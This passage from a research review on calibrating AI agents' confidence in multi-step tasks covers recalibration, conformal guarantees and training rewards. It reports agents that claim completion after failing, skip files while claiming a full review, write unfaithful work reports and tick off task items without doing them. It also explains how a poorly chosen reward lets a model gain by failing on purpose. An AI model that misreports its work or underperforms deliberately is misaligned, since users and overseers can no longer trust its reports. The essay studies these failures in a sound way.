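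To find out, researchers would need tasks divided into stages that a program can mark separately. Before each stage, the agent would state the chance that the stage goes right, the chance that the whole task succeeds if it does, and the chance that the task succeeds if it doesn't. The last figure is needed because of repair. For a coherent agent,

P(success) = P(right) × P(success if right) + P(wrong) × P(success if wrong).

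If an agent gives a stage an 80% chance of going right, and gives the whole task a 90% chance of succeeding if the stage goes right and a 30% chance if it goes wrong, its overall confidence should be 78%. Multiplying the first two figures gives only 72%, because it omits the 6% chance that the stage goes wrong and the task still succeeds. Comparing each of the agent's estimates with how often the event happened would show whether it overrates its work on the stages, its ability to recover, or neither.

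Zhao suggests stopping the same task at successive points to create versions of different lengths, running each version repeatedly, and planting errors to see whether agents recover. Asking the confidence questions in that experiment would test whether stated confidence falls with length at the right rate.

### What a report of "all done" is worth

Users seldom see a probability. The agent usually just reports that it has finished, and how much that is worth depends on how often it says the same after failing. If s is the success rate, f is the share of failures that the agent reports as successes, and it reports every real success, then

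chance that a reported success is real = s / (s + (1 − s) × f).

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) found that agents claimed success in 45% to 48% of their failures in some parts of tau2-bench, a test of customer-service agents. If an agent claims success in 47% of its failures, its reports of success are right 76% of the time when it succeeds on 60% of tasks, 53% when it succeeds on 35%, and 19% when it succeeds on 10%. A report of success should therefore carry less weight as tasks get longer. The share of failures reported as successes also varies widely. It was only 3% in a telecoms setting where the customer could also act on the system, and at that rate a report of success would be right 79% of the time even for an agent that succeeds on 10% of tasks.

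Agents' admissions of failure seem much more reliable than their claims of completion. *AgentSWE* (2026) had coding agents build other agents, then compared the builders' final reports with the record of what they had done. The record contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion. It contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, on a simple task of many steps, reading every file in a folder. The agents had to review a set of documents or code that fitted comfortably in their context. In 68% of 1,140 runs, they left at least one file completely unread. Of those incomplete reviews, 53% claimed to be complete and another 28% didn't mention the unread files. Even if every complete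 review also claimed to be complete, only 47% of such claims would have been true. Agents that made the claim falsely missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. The researchers designed the reviews to be demanding, so these rates may not apply to easier work.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) examined 435 work reports from ordinary use and found that 37% contained at least one unfaithful claim, meaning one that was false or unsupported. These claims were heavily clustered. The paper's scores for an automatic detector imply that about 20% of individual claims were unfaithful, with nearly six claims in the average report. If the claims had been independent, only about 27% of reports would have been free of unfaithful ones, but 63% were. Part of the gap arises because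 some reports contain many more claims than others. Of the affected reports, 62% contained two or more unfaithful claims, so a user who finds one should be much more suspicious of the rest.

Many of these reports described real work that fell short of the goal. One agent merged its changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the code and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong place and the user's request remained unfulfilled. In a case from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a developer asked for an item-by-item check that a feature worked. The agent reported that all 10 tasks were in place. The developer then tried the feature and got an error about a missing database column.

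An early mistake can also pass from one agent to the next. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that resumed someone else's work from a task list with most items ticked, although the code contained none of the changes. It ticked the remaining items and declared the task complete without modifying anything. Training agents to confess what they know they did wrong would not have prevented this, because the list gave the agent good reason to think the work was finished.

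## Ways of getting joint confidence that falls at the right rate

A model's claim that it has met every requirement would do less harm if it came with a roughly accurate probability of being true. Someone with records of past tasks can calculate this probability from the model's own confidence figures, and a developer can train the model to state a more accurate one. Most of these methods need answers already labeled by whether they met all the requirements.

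### Combining separate estimates

The simplest method is to ask the model for its confidence in each requirement and multiply the figures outside the model. This avoids any mistake the model makes in combining probabilities, but it compounds errors in the individual figures. If the model gives 0.95 for requirements that it meets 90% of the time, the product for ten requirements is 0.60, while the true probability of meeting all ten is 0.35 if they are independent. Each added requirement increases the ratio of the product to the true probability by about 6%, so the product is 1.7 times the true probability at ten requirements and 2.9 times at twenty.

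Dependence between steps often makes the product of their confidences too low, because successful steps tend to occur together. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in short chains of questions, overconfidence about single steps mattered more, and the product was too high. In longer tasks, dependence also had a substantial effect. The two errors may cancel on one set of tasks but not on the next.

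*Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) splits an agent's task into claims that must all hold and compares several ways of combining confidence in them. On the EnterpriseOps-Gym test, the product had the lowest calibration error. The paper also tested the geometric mean, a kind of average, which gives 0.95 for ten claims at 0.95 and so doesn't fall as more such claims are added. Boole's lower limit also did well, although it assumes that no two failures coincide. This may be because the confidences going into it were too high. If a model states 0.95 for each of ten independent requirements when the true figure is 0.90, the true joint probability is about 0.35. The lower limit gives 0.50, which is closer than the product's 0.60.

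It is safer to correct the model's confidence for each requirement before combining the numbers. For example, if the model states 0.95 for a requirement, that number can be replaced with how often the model met that kind of requirement in past answers after stating 0.95. The past tasks should have about as many requirements as the new one, since a requirement can be harder to meet alongside others.

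The next step is to correct for dependence. Suppose the corrected figure is 0.90 for each of ten requirements, but the model met all ten in 51% of past tasks, as in the earlier example with easy and hard tasks. Raising the product to a suitable power makes the two agree:

0.349^0.634 = 0.51.

The ten requirements then count as about six independent ones. The same power is a reasonable correction for other lists of ten, but not for lists of other lengths. In this example, it gives 0.87 for two requirements, where joint success is 0.82, and 0.26 for twenty, where joint success is 0.42.

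Modelling the cause of the dependence works better across lists of different lengths. One can assume that each answer has a single hidden quality, and that among answers of equal quality, meeting one requirement is independent of meeting the others. Past results show how much quality varies, and averaging over that variation gives the probability of meeting every requirement on a list of any length. Exam designers use the same idea, called item response theory, to separate a candidate's ability from the difficulty of the questions. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) fitted such a model to verdicts on separate marking criteria, and the single quality figure explained 73% to 85% of the dependence between pairs of criteria.

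Some requirements depend on each other much more strongly than formatting rules do. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), scores on five criteria had an average correlation of about 0.60 over 210 attempts. If five pass-or-fail requirements were that strongly correlated and each had a 0.90 chance of being met, a standard model of shared quality (the beta-binomial) would put the chance of meeting all five at about 0.82. Multiplying the five chances together gives only 0.59.

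If the model's confidence figures are saturated, correcting them by kind of requirement can restore the difference in confidence between avoiding a forbidden word and hitting an exact word count, but it can't separate a good answer from a bad one to the same task.

### Recalibrating by the number of requirements

Another option is to keep the model's single figure for the whole task and convert it into a success rate using past outcomes. The usual tool is *Platt scaling*, a logistic regression with the stated confidence as its input. It works in log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p):

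corrected log-odds = a + b × stated log-odds.

Past answers determine a and b. The formula doesn't take the length of the list as an input, so it can't correct for length directly. Suppose GPT-4o had stated 90% for every answer in the writing tests by Harada and colleagues, with equal numbers of tasks at each of five lengths. The correction would change every 90% to the overall success rate, regardless of length.

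| Requirements | Joint success | Corrected confidence | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 57% | −37 |
| 3 | 73% | 57% | −16 |
| 5 | 57% | 57% | 0 |
| 7 | 39% | 57% | +18 |
| 10 | 21% | 57% | +36 |

Adding a third term, c × the number of requirements, brings every error in this table below 10 points. The extra term matters when a model states the same confidence for different numbers of requirements. If its confidence instead fell too slowly but predictably, say to 0.86 at five requirements and 0.77 at ten, each number of requirements would have its own confidence value, and a flexible enough correction could convert each value without knowing how many requirements there were.

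Real models show the same pattern. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that confidence responded too little to difficulty, so models became more overconfident as tasks got harder and tended towards underconfidence as tasks got easier. *Zuse* (2026), a report on a model for European languages, gives a low overall calibration error, but the error ranges from 0.007 to 0.091 across sources of questions.

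Liu and Wu (2024), in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, found this problem in biographies written by language models. Standard corrections worked over the whole collection but failed within groups, such as biographies of women. One of their remedies is to find the combination of group and confidence level with the largest error, weighted by the combination's size, shift the confidence there by the average error, and repeat. A simpler one is to add group membership to the regression. Both kinds of remedy improved calibration within groups and over the whole collection. The same remedies could be applied to tasks grouped by number of requirements, such as those with one to three.

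A correction with one input needs few past examples. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026), a study of mathematical questions, 50 were enough for a substantial improvement. Corrections with more inputs need more examples, and each length range needs its own.

Platt scaling keeps answers in the same order, so it doesn't change AUROC. The regression can rank answers of equal length better only if its inputs include evidence about each answer.

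Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLMs for Text-to-SQL Parsing by Leveraging Sub-clause Frequencies*, provide such evidence for database queries. A model translates a question into SQL, the standard database language, and the query is right only if its parts work together. The researchers have the model write twenty alternative queries and count how many contain each clause of the chosen one. In one example, the clause that picked the wrong column appeared in only 15% of the alternatives. A logistic regression, fitted on about a thousand past queries, combines these shares with the probability the model assigned to the whole query.

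| Test and model | Calibration error, uncorrected | Platt scaling | With clause agreement | AUROC, Platt scaling | AUROC, with clause agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIDER, T5 3B | 0.163 | 0.062 | 0.026 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| SPIDER, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.416 | 0.044 | 0.024 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| BIRD, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.172 | 0.056 | 0.042 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| BIRD, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.234 | 0.055 | 0.031 | 0.67 | 0.72 |

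Ordinary Platt scaling accounts for most of the reduction in calibration error, but on BIRD it gave most of the smaller Llama model's queries a confidence near 0.3, whatever their quality. Using clause agreement spread those confidences out. The regression is fitted to whether whole queries were right or wrong, so it doesn't need to assume that clauses fail independently. The approach suits SQL because two queries can contain exactly the same clause, while two blog posts rarely contain the same sentence.

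Any of these corrections can go out of date. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) fitted a correction on ordinary text and then put the same text in capital letters. The model's accuracy fell from 68% to 50%, and its calibration error rose from 0.170 to 0.260. The old correction reduced the error to 0.169, while a new one fitted on the capitalized text reduced it to 0.116. A new version of the model or a new kind of requirement could also make a correction outdated.

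### Guarantees for a whole set of claims

*Conformal prediction* starts from the probability the user wants and adjusts the answer to reach it. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, apply it to answers that contain many factual claims:

1. Split a set of past answers into separate claims, and have people mark each claim true or false.
2. Score every claim for how likely it is to be true. Their best method had GPT-4 write five more answers and counted how many of them contained the claim.
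3. For each past answer, find the lowest cut-off that would remove all its false claims. If a false claim appears in three of the five extra answers, the cut-off must be above three.
4. Sort these cut-offs and choose one high enough for the desired share of answers. With 49 past answers and a target of 80%, it is the 40th from the bottom.
5. Remove every claim in the new answer that scores below the chosen cut-off, and join the rest into a text.

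The new answer also has a lowest safe cut-off, but it is unknown. If the new answer resembles the past ones, its cut-off is equally likely to have any rank among all fifty. So there is a 40 in 50, or 80%, chance that it is no higher than the chosen cut-off, in which case everything left in the answer is true. Failures within an answer can depend on one another in any way, because each past answer counts as a whole. The scores don't have to be calibrated either, although bad scores cause more true claims to be removed.

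In GPT-4's biographies, removing about half of all claims raised the share of answers with no false claims from about a quarter to 80%. For questions people had typed into Google, removing a quarter of the claims raised the share by about 15 percentage points. A biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy lost his date of birth and three award nominations but kept his career. The 80% is an average over possible sets of past answers used to set the cut-off for removing claims. With only about 25 answers in each set, the measured rate had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across sets.

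Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested the method on models that had reference texts to work from, and found that many filtered answers were empty or useless at high targets. An empty answer counts as a success because it contains no false claims. Better scoring of claims reduces this problem and doesn't require a large model. Small models that judge whether a reference text supports a claim matched or outperformed much larger language models, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

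The guarantee also depends on new cases resembling old ones. When Chen and colleagues set the cut-off using claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to answers from the smaller Qwen3-4B, accuracy could fall below the target, especially in mathematics. Accuracy could also fall below the target when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding enough false claims to the past answers restored the target accuracy but left many more answers empty. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) found that a guarantee failed when models were pressured to conform, and that setting the cut-off on similarly pressured cases restored the intended 90%.

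The answers used to choose a cut-off should also resemble the new answers in length. A cut-off chosen from a mixture of short and long answers can meet an 80% target overall but miss it on the long ones, which contain more claims that could be false. Liu and Wu's version sets different cut-offs for different groups, which could be defined by length.

A biography can leave out its subject's date of birth, but a user who set ten requirements needs the post to meet all ten, and removing the doubtful ones from the list doesn't make the post meet them. The user could still learn from the method that the post meets a particular seven requirements with 90% probability, and then check the other three by hand.

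*Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) makes doubtful claims vaguer instead of removing them. If a model's answers about the date of Brexit include 2019 and 2020, the claim can cover both years. Similarly, a model unsure of its word count could say that a text has between 190 and 210 words. That would be honest, but it wouldn't show whether the text meets a requirement of exactly 200 words.

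In reasoning and agent tasks, a later step may depend on one that the filter removed. *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models* (2026) therefore keeps a claim only if it also keeps the claims that support it.

Some conformal guarantees limit only the share of false claims, which is much weaker than limiting the chance that an answer contains any false claim. *IntroConformal* (2026) limits the average share of false claims among those it keeps. With a limit of 5%, every answer of twenty claims could contain one false claim, and then no answer would be entirely true.

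### Training on joint success

A developer can also train the model to state better probabilities. The training needs a *proper scoring rule*, a penalty that is lowest on average when the stated probability equals the true one. One such rule is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the answer meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't.

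Suppose joint success is 35%. A model that states 90% has a penalty of 0.01 when it succeeds and 0.81 when it fails, so its average penalty is

0.35 × 0.01 + 0.65 × 0.81 = 0.53.

If it states 35%, the average is

0.35 × 0.4225 + 0.65 × 0.1225 = 0.23.

No other figure does better than 35%, so the model gains by reporting that it will probably fail.

Scoring by the share of requirements met would remove this incentive. *Neither Over- nor Under-Constrained* (2026) uses such a score to evaluate personalised answers. If a model meets each requirement 90% of the time, its average score is 0.90 however long the list is. A model trained to predict that score would keep predicting 0.90 as lists grew, even though its chance of meeting every requirement fell.

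Some training methods already check whether an answer meets all of a task's requirements. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) treats an answer as a good example only if it passes a separate program's check for every requirement. *VerIF* (2025) uses programs to check length, format and keywords, and a language model to check the rest. Both train models to meet more requirements, but the same checks could supply the outcomes for a Brier score.

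Using the Brier score alone is dangerous, though, because a model can get a perfect score by failing on purpose and stating 0% confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by giving 1 point for a correct answer and subtracting the Brier penalty. If the model's stated confidence matches its chance of success, p, its average reward is p², so an answer that is more likely to be correct always gets a higher average reward. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared this reward with others. For each reward, the table gives the average for an honest attempt with a 35% chance of success, and the accuracy of a small Qwen model trained with that reward on questions about a set of texts.

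| Reward | Honest attempt | Deliberate failure at 0% confidence | Accuracy on easy, medium and hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.35 | 0 | 63%, 43%, 21% |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 0.12 | 0 | 63%, 42%, 20% |
| Correctness minus twice the penalty | −0.11 | 0 | 53%, 23%, 10% |
| Brier penalty only | −0.23 | 0 | 0%, 0%, 0% |

With the doubled penalty, a model earns a higher expected reward by failing deliberately whenever its chance of success is below one half. The model lost proportionally more accuracy on hard questions, and models trained this way sometimes answered "Unknown" with zero confidence. A model is least likely to meet every requirement when the list is long, so a badly chosen reward would teach it to give up on long lists first.

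Damani and colleagues' reward greatly improved calibration. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. Calibration error was 0.03, compared with 0.37 after training for correctness alone, and accuracy was almost the same (62% and 63%). On mathematics, the error was 0.10 instead of 0.26. On six kinds of question outside the training data, it was 0.21 instead of 0.46, which is still large. The model's confidences in competing answers added up to about 1 on familiar questions and to more than 1 on unfamiliar ones.

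The improvement also varies with difficulty. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models trained with this reward still overstated their chances by 23 to 52 points on three hard tests and were underconfident on an easier one. An extra training stage beforehand, meant to give the model better initial confidence, cut the largest error from 52 points to 31. If the same pattern holds for lists of requirements, training could leave confidence too low on short lists and too high on long ones.

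Training on lists of many lengths should help, because the model then gets a lower penalty if it adjusts its confidence to the length. At GPT-4o's success rates in the table above, a model that stated 90% every time would have an average Brier penalty of 0.36. Stating 57% every time would lower the penalty to 0.25, and stating the actual success rate for each length would lower it to 0.18. Training on lists of a single length could produce the first improvement, but it would not reward the model for adjusting its confidence to the length.

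The joint outcome also gives little information to train on, because a failed answer to ten requirements shows only that the model missed at least one. *RL-ARC* (2026) rewards calibration in the confidence a model states about both its reasoning and its answer. A reward for lists could similarly score the model's confidence in each requirement as well as its joint confidence, which for ten requirements would give eleven results per answer instead of one. Tan and colleagues' theory covers only answers that are entirely right or wrong, and they leave partial credit to future work, so this kind of reward would need its own check that a model can never gain reward by failing on purpose.
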